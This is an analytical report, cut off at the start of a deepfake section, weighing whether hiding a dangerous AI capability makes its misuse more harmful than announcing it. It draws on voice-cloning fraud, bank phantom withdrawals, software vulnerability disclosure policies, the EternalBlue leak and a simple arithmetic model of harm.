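# Secrecy and publicity in limited AI releases: does hiding a capability make its misuse more harmful?

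## The claim, and how secrecy can raise or lower harm

A company that builds an AI system with a dangerous new ability has to decide who may use the system and, separately, what to tell everyone else. It can give the system to a few customers without telling anyone else, or give it to the same customers and publish an account of what it can do. These two decisions are easy to treat as one if we assume that a dangerous capability is safest when few people have it and few have heard of it.

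The claim is that misuse of an available capability does more harm when the likely victims, and the institutions that should protect them, do not know that such a thing is possible than it would if they knew. This report calls that situation *capability obscurity*, which is not an established term. The obvious objection is that publicity also informs wrongdoers.

Suppose, for example, that a firm builds software that can imitate anyone's voice from a short recording, at a time when nobody outside a few laboratories has heard of voice cloning. The firm licenses the software to twenty film studios and requires them to keep it secret. A technician at one studio copies it and uses it to phone a retired woman in her son's voice, saying he has had a car accident and needs £4,000 by the evening. She sends the money. It doesn't occur to her to call her son and check, because she believes she has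 just spoken to him. Her bank later points out that she made the payment herself, and the police officer who takes her statement suspects her son.

If the firm had announced the software and licensed it to the same twenty studios, the technician could still have made the call, but the woman might have hung up and dialled her son's number.

### Access, existence and method

Releases differ in who can use a capability, who knows it exists, and who knows how it works, and the example depends on distinguishing these three groups.

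| | Who can use it | Who knows it exists | Who knows how it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet release | A few chosen users | The developer and those users | The developer, perhaps some users |
| Announced restricted release | A few chosen users | Anyone who follows the news | The developer, perhaps some users |
| Open release | Anyone | Anyone who follows the news | Anyone with the skill to study it |

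The claim mainly compares a quiet release with an announced restricted release, because only awareness differs between them. Quiet and open releases differ in both access and awareness, so if an open release leads to more harm, nobody can tell which difference caused it. Showing that giving everyone a dangerous tool does more harm than hiding it provides evidence about access, but does not refute the claim that ignorance of a capability makes its misuse more harmful.

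Developers also use the term *staged release* for releasing a system in steps, by model size or by group of users, with time between steps to watch for harm. According to the forum post *Staged release*, the term once referred to OpenAI's 2019 release of successively larger versions of its language model GPT-2, but now covers almost any release that starts small. A staged release can be quiet or announced, so calling a release staged does not establish what the public knows about it.

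In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal theorist Pozen (2010) uses a distinction between shallow and deep secrets that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988. An employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her, but not what anyone said there, faces a shallow secret. If she doesn't know the meeting happened, the secret is deep. The target of a shallow secret can decide whether to investigate and can take precautions in the meantime, while the target of a perfectly deep secret can do neither, however vigilant she is. An announced restricted release is a shallow secret, and a quiet release comes close to a deep one.

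It only comes close, for two reasons that Pozen gives in discussing state secrets. First, a secret's depth is a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. A firm that tells banks about voice cloning but not the public has made its secret shallower without publishing anything. Second, depth depends on how generally one describes the secret. An employee who knows that her boss must assess her at some point cannot be completely surprised by an assessment meeting. Similarly, a public that knows computers can fake things is not completely ignorant of voice cloning, though it may still know too little to avoid paying a scammer.

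### How ignorance adds harm

Secrecy raises harm most directly when people don't know a capability exists and so don't check for its misuse. Zhang, Xian and Schuab, in *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, interviewed seven people about scams that used AI-generated media. Most had seen little harmful use of the technology before and thought of it as entertainment. During the scams, they relied on familiar voices and social context rather than checking. Seven interviews cannot establish how common this is or whether a warning would have helped.

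Two experiments with Scottish participants, reported in Kirk's *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'* (2026), provide better evidence on warnings. In each, 150 people classified voices as human or AI. Those who first read a short message explaining that AI can produce authentic Scottish accents and dialects gave significantly fewer "human" answers. A message warning of the risks of AI deception had no measurable effect unless it also included the information about capability. These results are close to the evidence needed to show that hiding a capability makes its misuse more harmful.

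How much the messages helped is less clear. The listeners were sorting voices for a researcher, which is calmer than hearing a son in distress. Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* adds that the messages made people more cautious but no better at telling real voices from artificial ones. This may not matter much for fraud, because a suspicious person can ring back even if she can't tell the difference by ear.

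Ignorance can also lead an institution to disbelieve the victim. The best-documented example in this literature comes from banking. In the early 1990s, customers of British banks complained of "phantom withdrawals", cash machine debits they had not made. According to Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, the banks denied that their systems were ever at fault and told these customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives must have robbed them. The Independent's *Lax banks blamed for vanishing cash* reported that banks took some persistent complainants to court for deception.

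Such disbelief is hard to overcome. When bank staff stole cards and codes, the withdrawals usually appeared at machines near the victim's home. The banks had reasoned that a computer fault would scatter withdrawals at random around the country, so they took the local pattern as proof that customers had been careless and became more confident that there was no fraud.

If people don't believe an attack is possible, they build no defence against it or build the wrong one. Anderson found that designers of bank security systems had prepared for sophisticated codebreaking, while most of the actual frauds came from implementation blunders and management failures. The designers had little to learn from because banks published almost nothing about what had gone wrong. In aviation, investigators publish the causes of crashes, so the industry can learn from them.

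Then there is the counting. British banks kept no central record of complaints, and so could not follow patterns of fraud. In June 1992 a Treasury minister put the error rate at no more than two transactions in three million. Under the pressure of a lawsuit the figure moved to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, then one in 34,000. Anderson's own best guess was about one in 10,000, which is 150 times the minister's figure. (These rates include honest errors as well as thefts.)

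The cash machines are an imperfect parallel. Everybody knew that the machines existed, but few knew how to defraud them. The banks also had a financial motive to disbelieve claims of fraud, which publicity alone would not have removed. In the United States, regulators made banks refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove fraud by the customer, and Anderson credits this rule with encouraging better security. Liability therefore explains some of the improvement that might otherwise be credited to awareness. The point about counting still applies to AI. If misuse of a hidden capability goes unrecorded, a clean record is poor evidence that a quiet release was harmless, though it is not evidence of hidden harm either.

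### Who could misuse a limited release

These harms arise only if somebody misuses the capability. If every chosen user is honest and nobody else can get hold of the system, the public isn't harmed by not knowing about it. The claim therefore depends on there being an attacker, who could come from four places.

Approved users may use the system for purposes the developer did not intend. Insiders, at the developer or at a customer, may copy it or lend out their access, as the technician did. Thieves may break in, and independent discoverers may build the same thing without access to the release. Restricted access can leak quickly. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of unauthorised users reached Mythos, a restricted model from the AI company Anthropic, on the day it was announced, partly because one of them worked for a third-party contractor. They had not used it for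 cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

Restrictions on access do not constrain people who discover the capability on their own. If such discoveries are likely, secrecy denies victims a warning while keeping little from the most capable attackers. Secrecy looks much better when independent discovery is unlikely and the approved users are trustworthy.

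### How publicity adds harm

There are countless ways to do damage, but most are not worth the trouble, so wrongdoers have to search for the ones that are. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, uses this to explain the *attention hazard*, the risk that publicity points wrongdoers to an idea they would otherwise have missed or passed over. Even if the idea has been in the open literature for years, widespread public worry can help a criminal pick it out from the rest.

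Publicity can also speed up imitation. Bostrom observes that showing something is possible makes others more likely to succeed in repeating it, and the nuclear bomb is the standard example. Imitators who know the goal is reachable no longer have to fear wasting years on an impossibility. This counts against announcing a restricted release, since the announcement reveals that the capability is possible even if the developer withholds every detail of its method. Conspicuous withholding, such as declaring a product too dangerous to sell, can also attract interest. Secrets are alluring, and an adversary who sees others trying hard to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable.

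Warnings can also harm honest people. If a warning makes listeners more suspicious but no better at telling real from fake, as in the Scottish experiments, they will probably turn away some genuine callers along with the false ones. A guilty person can also exploit the general doubt by dismissing a genuine recording as a fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) adapts Bostrom's hazard categories to machine learning and identifies whom each hazard helps. An attention hazard helps people who had not realised that a new technology could serve their ends. A data hazard, such as published code or a trained model, helps those who have some technical skill but no first-rate researchers. A product hazard, finished software that anyone can run, helps people with almost no skill or only a weak motive, such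 as those who deceive strangers for fun. An announced restricted release creates mainly an attention hazard, while an open release can create all three and helps far more people.

They also describe a path from a new capability to sustained misuse, with voice cloning as their example. The first stage is awareness. A scammer has to notice that cloning could help, and may have to persuade a superior that it is worth the cost. The next stage, deployment, depends on whether the scammer can hire someone able to work the software, whether that person can reproduce it from what is public or remove a safeguard such as a consent check, and whether it fits into an existing business. Voice cloning fits very well into telephone fraud, especially where callers can easily falsify the number that appears on the victim's screen. Finally, misuse continues only if it is profitable and the scammers can tell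 that it is.

Publicity affects both ends of this path. At the start, it makes more people aware that the fraud is possible. At the end, it can make the fraud less profitable, because victims check and companies build defences. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that avoiding talk of malicious uses limits the attention hazard, but that some public concern may be necessary before telephone companies will spend money on making numbers harder to falsify. They also describe an "access ratchet", meaning that a tool is hard to take back once it has become easy to use and has proved profitable. A warning is therefore more useful before that point than after it.

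### What decides the balance

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. They were responding to AI researchers who had borrowed arguments for openness from computer security. In that field, a *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and a *patch* is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that somebody attacks before the software's maker knows of it or has a patch. Zero-days are the closest analogy in software to capability obscurity, although users at least know in general that programs have flaws.

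Shevlane and Dafoe begin with *counterfactual possession*, the chance that attackers or defenders would have obtained the knowledge without its publication. The more likely attackers are to discover it themselves or learn it from one another, the less publication adds to the danger. But Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that a rival will publish the same result next month. They say a researcher should ask what the whole field should decide, since otherwise everyone could offer the same excuse. Among defenders, a large internet platform employs many AI researchers and may well make a discovery before any criminal does, in which case publication teaches it little. The retired woman with the telephone employs none, so she is less likely to learn of the discovery without publication.

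Attackers also have to be able to apply the knowledge, which means coming across the publication, understanding it and having whatever else the attack requires. The people who gain most are in the paper's "Goldilocks zone": they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to have discovered it themselves. Where the zone lies depends on what is released. A scientific insight mainly helps very capable groups that could not quite have reached it alone, code helps weaker ones, and a trained model helps those who could not afford the training. If this is right, announcing that something is possible without revealing the method should help only a fairly small group near the top of the skill range. That is a reason to expect an announced restricted release to create some new attackers, but far fewer than an open release would.

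A publication may help defenders by suggesting a solution or simply by warning them of a threat. The warning's value depends on whether they already knew of the threat. Another warning is redundant when a technology has one obvious misuse that everybody expects, but news of a particular weakness is valuable when there are many hidden ones. Under capability obscurity, defenders by definition don't know of the threat, so a warning is never redundant, and this gives the claim its strength.

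But a warning protects people only if they can act on it, so Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a fix exists. Some viruses resist vaccination. No country can adequately shield its cities from nuclear bombs, and publishing uranium enrichment techniques in the 1960s would have given India and Pakistan more power to destroy each other's cities without helping them protect their own. Shevlane and Dafoe add in a footnote, which deserves more attention than they give it, that basic knowledge of the bomb, such as the size of the explosion and the danger of fallout, would have been useful for defence. Knowing that the weapon existed and what it did helped people protect themselves a little, even though knowing how to build it did not. An announcement that describes a capability's effects but withholds the method tries to provide the first kind of knowledge without the second.

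A fix may also exist but cost too much to install everywhere. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key and its lock. The only completely effective remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Software is much easier to fix. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw entirely, and many computers install it automatically. This is a reasonable case for publishing software vulnerabilities once the maker has had time to prepare. The practice is called coordinated disclosure, and it often comes with a deadline.

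Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse more often exploits social habits, which are harder to patch. They cite a 2019 fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's tendency to take a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking. That habit is useful and deeply ingrained, and no software update can quickly remove it. Automatic detection would help only to a limited extent. A working detector might have to listen in on private calls, use a lot of computing power and raise false alarms about ordinary conversations, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and in a larger fraction than in computer security. They leave aside the wider consequences of scientific openness, most of which they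 consider beneficial.

This is a good argument against assuming that openness protects, but a weaker one for silence. Shevlane and Dafoe mainly have in mind publications that hand over methods, code or models, which resemble an open release more than an announcement. Software and habits also differ in a way that favours the claim. A computer user who learns of a vulnerability often remains exposed until somebody else writes the patch. A person who learns that voices can be cloned already has a crude defence, because she can hang up and ring back. But she and everyone else must remember to do this on every call.

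The slogan that there is no "security through obscurity" is about defenders who hide their defences, so it does not settle the matter either. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argues that such secrecy works best against a first attack and poorly when attackers can probe easily and repeatedly, since each probe teaches them something. A quiet release hides the attack instead, so surprise should help attackers most against the earliest victims and less as those victims talk. That advantage fades only if somebody believes the victims, which the British bank customers could not count on.

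### A simple model

A little arithmetic shows how these considerations trade off. The numbers are invented, and serve only as illustration. Let

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate,

and suppose that each attacker makes 100 attempts. Under a quiet release there are 20 attackers, and because nobody checks, 30% of attempts succeed. That gives 600 successes. Under an announced restricted release the publicity draws in ten more attackers, but wary targets cut the success rate to 10%, which gives 300. Under an open release the success rate falls further, to 5%, but there are now 2,000 attackers and 10,000 successes.

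With attempts per attacker fixed, the announced release does less harm than the quiet one exactly when

quiet success rate ÷ announced success rate > announced attackers ÷ quiet attackers.

Publicity therefore reduces harm only if it cuts the success rate by a larger factor than it multiplies the number of attackers. Here it cuts the success rate by a factor of three and multiplies the attackers by one and a half, so announcing reduces harm. It would no longer do so if the success rate fell only to 20%, or if the publicity brought the number of attackers to 60. The open release fails this test by a wide margin. It has 100 times as many attackers as the quiet release, so its success rate would have to be below 0.3% for it to do less harm.

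In the rule's limiting case, a quiet release has no attackers and so causes no harm, and an announcement that creates even one successful attacker makes matters worse. An announcement is therefore more likely to increase harm for a developer with excellent security and honest customers than for one whose system has already leaked.

The formula also leaves out changes in how many attempts each attacker makes. Publicity may change that number, for instance if imitators automate the fraud, and the number of successful frauds then depends on both the fall in the success rate and the rise in total attempts. The formula also leaves out differences in how much harm each fraud does. A victim whose bank believes her may recover her money, so the same number of frauds can do more damage where nobody accepts that the fraud is possible.

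The 10% success rate is perhaps the most optimistic number in the example, because an announcement does not reach everyone. Suppose that attempts succeed 30% of the time against people who have not heard of the capability and 5% of the time against people who have. The news must then reach 80% of the targets to bring the overall rate down to 10%. With 30 attackers, it must reach 40% just to match the harm under silence. Real warnings spread slowly. Abertay University cites a Starling Bank survey in which nearly 46% of UK adults did not know that voice-cloning scams exist. If the news in the example had reached only the other 54%, the success rate would be 16.5%, and 30 attackers would succeed 495 times, somewhat fewer than the 600 under silence. With 40 attackers, the total would be 660, and the announcement would have done more harm than good.

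## How software vulnerabilities came to be disclosed

Security researchers have argued for decades about when a warning helps victims and when it helps attackers, and they have measured the effects more carefully than people in most fields. Someone who finds a flaw in a popular program can tell the company that makes it, tell the public, exploit it or sell it. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) puts the market price of a new flaw at between $5,000 and $500,000. Whatever the finder does, other people keep running the program, and most of them will learn of the flaw late or not at all.

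### From private reports to deadlines

People who found a flaw in software were expected, as a courtesy, to tell its maker privately and wait. Makers had little reason to hurry, because a flaw that customers had never heard of lost them no sales, and fixing it took programmers away from work that customers would pay for. The CERT Coordination Center, which Carnegie Mellon University has run since 1988, collected reports of flaws and kept them confidential until a patch was ready. Researchers complained that makers were slow to act on the reports.

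In the 1990s many researchers gave up waiting and posted their findings to public mailing lists, of which Bugtraq, started in 1993, was the best known. A post often included an *exploit*, code that takes advantage of the flaw. Publishing everything at once, whether or not a patch existed, became known as *full disclosure*. Its supporters knew that attackers read the lists too, which put customers at a risk they had not agreed to. According to Bilge and Dumitras, the supporters were counting on a rise in attacks, because a maker whose customers are under attack has a strong reason to write a patch.

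Coordinated disclosure, also called "responsible disclosure", was the compromise. OpenAI borrowed the second phrase when it held back GPT-2. In the version that Google's researchers followed for more than a decade, the software's maker decided how long the public had to wait to learn of a flaw, on the theory that publishing before a patch exposes users for no good reason. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, was dissatisfied with the results because many fixes took over six months and makers never fixed some of the flaws.

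Whether six months matters depends on who else knows about the flaw. If only the finder and the maker know, the maker can take its time and nobody gets hurt. But Willis (2020), writing for Project Zero, reports that the team regularly finds flaws that attackers had already found and used. In those cases, a private report leaves the victims unaware of a flaw the attackers already know about. In 2000, CERT set a 45-day limit on how long it would keep a flaw secret. Project Zero, which began in 2014, chose 90 days and made a point of enforcing it.

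### The 90-day rule

Project Zero sends the maker a detailed technical description of the flaw and notice of a 90-day deadline for patching it. If the maker gets a patch to users in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that people have time to install it. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway. The maker can have up to 14 days' grace if it commits to shipping a patch within that time, but the details still come out by day 120. If the maker says it will not fix the flaw, the team publishes immediately.

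The maker has much less time to fix a flaw that attackers are already using. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the deadline is then seven days, with three days' grace. This rule applies the idea of counterfactual possession, since some attackers already have the method, although publication could still teach it to others.

Software makers mostly meet Google Project Zero's 90-day deadline. Between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025, the team counted 1,927 flaws, of which makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. One maker responded 40% faster over a seven-year period, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are the team's own figures, and they have no comparison group. The team also acknowledges that some makers put its reports ahead of those without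 a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people found.

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang used data from the early 2000s to compare how quickly software companies patched flaws before and after the public knew of them. They estimated that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment. This is the best-known evidence that publicity makes companies patch flaws faster.

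The evidence is less certain than it looks. The Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the part of the team's data that came from the US National Vulnerability Database. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. The post reasonably suggests that this is because finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and makers patch those first. After adjusting for severity and other differences, it concludes that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer.

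But the post's interpretation of its results seems to be backwards. Its model estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so a positive coefficient means a faster patch. The coefficients for severe flaws and for open-source software are positive, as one would expect if makers patch these sooner. The average effect of private reporting is also positive, so unless the post has mislabelled that variable, its model agrees with the raw figures that private reports got quicker patches. The model also fits the data poorly. These problems don't refute the result of Arora and his colleagues, who had better data, but they mean that the post doesn't give that result the independent support it appears to.

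The 60 flaws that Google Project Zero published without a patch are the hardest part of its policy to defend. Project Zero argues that publishing them barely helped attackers. A modern attack usually needs a chain of several flaws, and a report typically describes only one. Anyone able to build the rest of the chain could probably have found another flaw to complete it. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, very few attackers are skilled enough to use the report but unable to manage without it. A patch also tends to follow soon after a missed deadline.

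That argument depends on how much work the publication leaves for the attacker to do. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* found that, among flaws that attackers used at all, those with published exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity. Some of this difference must come from selection, because researchers and criminals are drawn to the same flaws, but the selection would have to be strong to explain all of it. Organisations also took about ten days longer to repair a flaw when the code came out first, which weakens the case for publishing working exploits to put pressure on makers.

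### Announcing a flaw without describing it

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial that is closer to an announced restricted release than anything else in software. Within about a week of reporting a flaw to the maker of a product, the team now publishes the names of the maker and the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). It withholds the technical details, and anything else it thinks would help someone find the flaw, until the usual time.

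Public notice that a report is pending is meant to help companies further down the supply chain. A firm that designs graphics chips may fix its driver (the software that runs the chip) in March, but a phone owner is protected only when the phone's manufacturer builds that fix into an update and the owner installs it. Willis calls the delay before the manufacturer builds in the fix the "upstream patch gap". A manufacturer that knows a report is pending can ask the chip designer about it and prepare an update. Project Zero had generally refused to share full reports with affected companies in confidence, because it had seen such arrangements lead to leaks and slower patches. A public notice gives every manufacturer the same limited information, and nobody has to keep it secret.

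In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on security, had mixed feelings about the change. Willis concedes that it may bring unwelcome attention to makers with no companies downstream of them, since nobody else can do anything about their flaws. He is confident that the change won't help attackers, because everybody already assumes that complicated software has flaws, and an attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that there is one somewhere in Apple's image-handling code.

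But if the notice gives attackers almost no useful information, it doesn't give most users much either. They can't switch off the code that displays images, and they already know they should install updates. News of a new kind of capability can be more useful to both groups because it is more surprising. In 2018, for example, people threatened by voice imitation, and people who might exploit it, would have learned much more from "software can now imitate your son's voice" than from "Windows has another flaw". Project Zero's trial is good evidence that an organisation can announce that something exists while keeping the method secret, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the existence itself is surprising.

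There is also little evidence yet on whether the trial is achieving its aim. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of reported flaws, was still growing in November 2026. It has a column for the date when the first known user's device received protection, which is the date that matters for the patch gap, but the entry was "Unknown" for roughly four in five of the flaws that makers had dealt with in 2026. Six flaws had passed their deadlines without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

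### How long attacks go unnoticed

Bilge and Dumitras measured how long zero-day attacks go on before the public hears of the flaw. Symantec, an antivirus company, had records from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to let it log the program files they downloaded. The researchers took files that Symantec had since identified as attacks on particular flaws and searched the old logs for the earliest download. If it came before the flaw was publicly disclosed, they had found a zero-day attack that could have gone unnoticed at the time.

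They found 18 flaws that attackers had used in this way between 2008 and 2011, 11 of which were not previously known to have been zero-days. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Dumitraș's *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* gives a median of eight months. These durations are minimums, because an earlier attack could have hit a computer outside the sample or happened before the logs began. The method also misses flaws that were never disclosed, which may have stayed secret the longest.

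After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, and between 183 and 85,000 more variants of the malicious files appeared each day. Of the flaws that attackers began exploiting only after disclosure, 42% were under attack within 30 days.

Both sides of the disclosure debate can use this study. Supporters of secrecy can cite the 100,000-fold increase as evidence that publication made rare attacks common, since 15 of the 18 flaws had been used on fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines before disclosure. Supporters of disclosure can reply that the attacks had already been going on for most of a year, that no victim could have bought a defence, and that this would have continued until someone disclosed the flaws.

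The study cannot settle the argument because it counts attacks rather than harm. The figures from before disclosure count downloads of malicious files that nothing on the computer recognised. The figures from after disclosure count files that Symantec's software detected and had a chance to stop. A thousand detected attacks might do less damage than ten unnoticed downloads, particularly if those ten were aimed at a target such as a defence contractor. But attacks after disclosure could still harm the many people who had neither antivirus software nor the patch.

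Unpatched machines were probably the majority at first. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of how quickly computers receive patches, found that when an exploit came out, typically no more than 14% of vulnerable machines had the patch. Under the previous section's model, if patches were the only defence, attempts would still succeed at least 86% as often as before, so a rise in attempts of more than about 16% would increase the harm. Bilge and Dumitras measured much larger rises. Publishing the method therefore very likely increased the harm in the first days, and the benefit came later as more machines received the patch. None of these numbers isolates the effect of announcing only that a flaw exists, because the disclosures in the study generally revealed much more.

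### How often others find the same flaw

A government that keeps a software flaw secret so that it can use it for spying is relying on nobody else finding it. Until 2017 there was little evidence about how likely others were to do so. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, analysed records of more than 200 exploits collected between 2002 and 2016 by a private group, called BUSBY in the study. More than half of the underlying flaws were still unknown to the public.

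They estimated that an exploit and its flaw survive for 6.9 years on average after discovery. A quarter last less than a year and a half, and another quarter last more than nine and a half years. No characteristic of a flaw, such as its type or the system it affected, reliably predicted how long it would survive, although the sample may have been too small to reveal one that did. Once the group had found a usable flaw, it typically took only 22 days to write a working exploit.

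Other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection in a typical year, below 1% over 90 days, and 40% over the whole 14 years. Somebody holding 100 secret flaws would therefore expect others to disclose about six of them in the next year. This suggests that a 90-day embargo is fairly safe, since rivals rarely find the same flaw within three months, and that hoarding flaws is fairly safe too.

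The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether the government should keep a software flaw secret or report it to the maker. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose one. Ablon and Bogart also give the counterargument that the rediscovery rate is above zero, and even a small chance of an adversary finding the same flaw may justify telling the maker immediately if the harm would be great enough.

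Willis's report that Project Zero regularly finds flaws attackers already use may not conflict with the 5.7% figure, because the two may concern different flaws. Project Zero concentrates on software that attackers care about, while Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups may search in different places and use different methods from people who publish. The RAND measure also counts a flaw as found by others only if they made it public. It therefore misses secret rediscoveries, such as those by a rival intelligence service, which are the ones capability obscurity is about. The true rate of rediscovery must be at least as high as the measured one.

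### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The RAND figures also leave out theft. The US National Security Agency found a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and wrote an exploit for it called EternalBlue. The exploit could take over a vulnerable machine without its owner clicking on anything. The Washington Post later reported that the agency used EternalBlue for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that somebody had stolen the exploit.

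Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017 for the versions of Windows it still supported. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, EternalBlue. On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, scrambling the files on each one and demanding about $300 to restore them. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

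People often cite WannaCry, which used an exploit leaked from an intelligence agency, as proof that keeping flaws secret is dangerous. It at least shows that restricting a tool to a small group of authorised users doesn't guarantee that it stays with them, even when they have strong reasons to guard it. This should worry an AI developer that relies on a short list of trusted customers.

The case is weaker as evidence about ignorance. By the time WannaCry appeared, the patch had been out for 59 days and the exploit had been public for 28. The victims had not installed the patch, or their version of Windows was too old to get one until Microsoft made an exception after the attack. A warning existed, but either it didn't reach them or they didn't act on it. Capability obscurity describes the earlier period between the theft and the March patch, when an outsider had the exploit and no Windows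 user could have known. The damage in that period is much harder to count because nobody was looking for it.

It would probably have been better to tell Microsoft years earlier. Some hospitals would still have been running unpatched machines in 2017, but an older patch would have reached many more computers, and the thieves would have stolen something much less useful. Telling Microsoft earlier would also have meant giving up five years of intelligence, whose value outsiders can't judge. The March announcement seems hardest to defend, because it presented the flaw as serious but left out the theft of a working exploit for it. Disclosing the theft would have taught the thieves nothing and might have persuaded more hospitals to install the patch quickly.

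### A flaw that nobody could patch

Microsoft could write a patch, but Matt Blaze, the computer scientist who published the master-key method in 2003, had no comparable fix to offer. His method works because a lock that opens with both an ordinary key and a master key lets the holder of the ordinary key test the master's notches one at a time. A key with six notches and ten possible depths for each has a million combinations, but testing one notch at a time takes at most 54 tries.

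Locksmiths were furious and called Blaze irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe treat the quarrel as a clash of cultures between a computer scientist used to publishing flaws and a trade used to keeping them quiet. A tenant in a large building has little say over its locks, and they argue that phrases like "let users decide for themselves" carry over assumptions from computing about how easy a flaw is to fix.

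But the locksmiths' position had a weakness. Blaze reported that some of them wrote to tell him their trade had known the trick for years. If so, a fair number of people already knew the secret, perhaps including some dishonest ones, while the managers who bought master-key systems did not. Had they been told, the managers would still have had no perfect remedy, but they could have kept their most sensitive rooms off the master system or fitted an alarm, and they could have asked about the flaw before buying another system.

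Blaze probably could not have warned managers without also teaching burglars. Even if he had announced only that anyone with an ordinary key can work out the master key, a curious person with a few blank keys could probably have figured out how. Project Zero can name a product without giving the flaw away because the product may contain millions of lines of code. Announcing that a method exists while withholding the details works only when the method is still hard to find once people know it exists.

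### Faster attacks in 2025 and 2026

Disclosure policies assume that defenders have some time between when the public hears of a flaw and when attackers use it. The average gap, as measured by Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, fell from 63 days in 2018 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*) to 32 days in 2021–22 and five in 2023 (DeepStrike, *Zero Day Exploit Statistics 2025*). Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts the latest estimate at minus seven days, meaning that the average attack began a week before the patch came out.

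Mandiant averages only over flaws that attackers used, and a few long-running secret attacks can lower the average a lot, so a negative figure doesn't mean that every flaw is attacked before anybody can fix it. The security firm VulnCheck reports a simpler measure, the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day the flaw appeared in the public catalogue. According to Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics*, this share rose from 23.6% in 2024 to just under 29% in 2025, so about seven in ten exploited flaws still showed no sign of attack until after publication.

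Flaws that attackers exploit now seem to come under attack sooner after publication than they used to. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures how long after publication a flaw gets onto the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack. The median fell from 8.5 days to five, and the mean from 61 to 28.5. The number of new, serious flaws with confirmed attacks rose from 71 to 146 in a year, still under 1% of all flaws disclosed.

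If more attacks begin before a vulnerability is published, silence protects fewer people, and the case for warning them early is stronger. If attackers also move faster after publication, each published technical detail does more harm. Together, these trends favour something like Project Zero's trial, in which the warning comes early and the method comes late, at least where someone can act on the warning.

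Kutscher reports that Mandiant saw attackers using language models in 2025 but attributes the vast majority of successful break-ins to ordinary human and organisational failures. The figures therefore mostly describe the world before AI could find flaws and write exploits on a large scale. If AI makes both tasks much quicker, the 5.7% that Ablon and Bogart measured probably underestimates the future rate, because two people using similar models on the same program are likely to find similar flaws. The 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing a patch would also look generous, because attackers already study patches to work out what they repair, and software can speed up that work.

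Project Zero has not shortened its deadline in response. Flaws that it reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 became due on 28 January 2027, 90 days later. Google's Big Sleep, which uses AI to find flaws, joined the 2025 trial on the same terms. One difficulty with a shorter deadline is that makers fix flaws at very different speeds. In April 2026 the volunteers behind FreeType, a program that draws text on screens, fixed one flaw on the day they received the report and two others within a day. Imagination, which designs graphics chips, took 101 days to fix a flaw reported that February. A 30-day deadline would have made no difference to FreeType, but the details of Imagination's flaw would have been published 71 days before there was a fix.

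## Deepfakes and the people first harmed by them

A *deepfake* is a video, picture or recording in which software has swapped one person's face or voice for another's, or fabricated something a real person appears to say or do. The word comes from the username of a Reddit member who, in late 2017, began posting pornographic videos that appeared to show famous actresses. For a few weeks, hardly anybody outside Reddit knew that an amateur with a home computer could do this. That was close to capability obscurity, although nobody had restricted access to the technique. Its components were free online, and anyone with enough skill and patience could have combined them.

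### From one Reddit user to a free app

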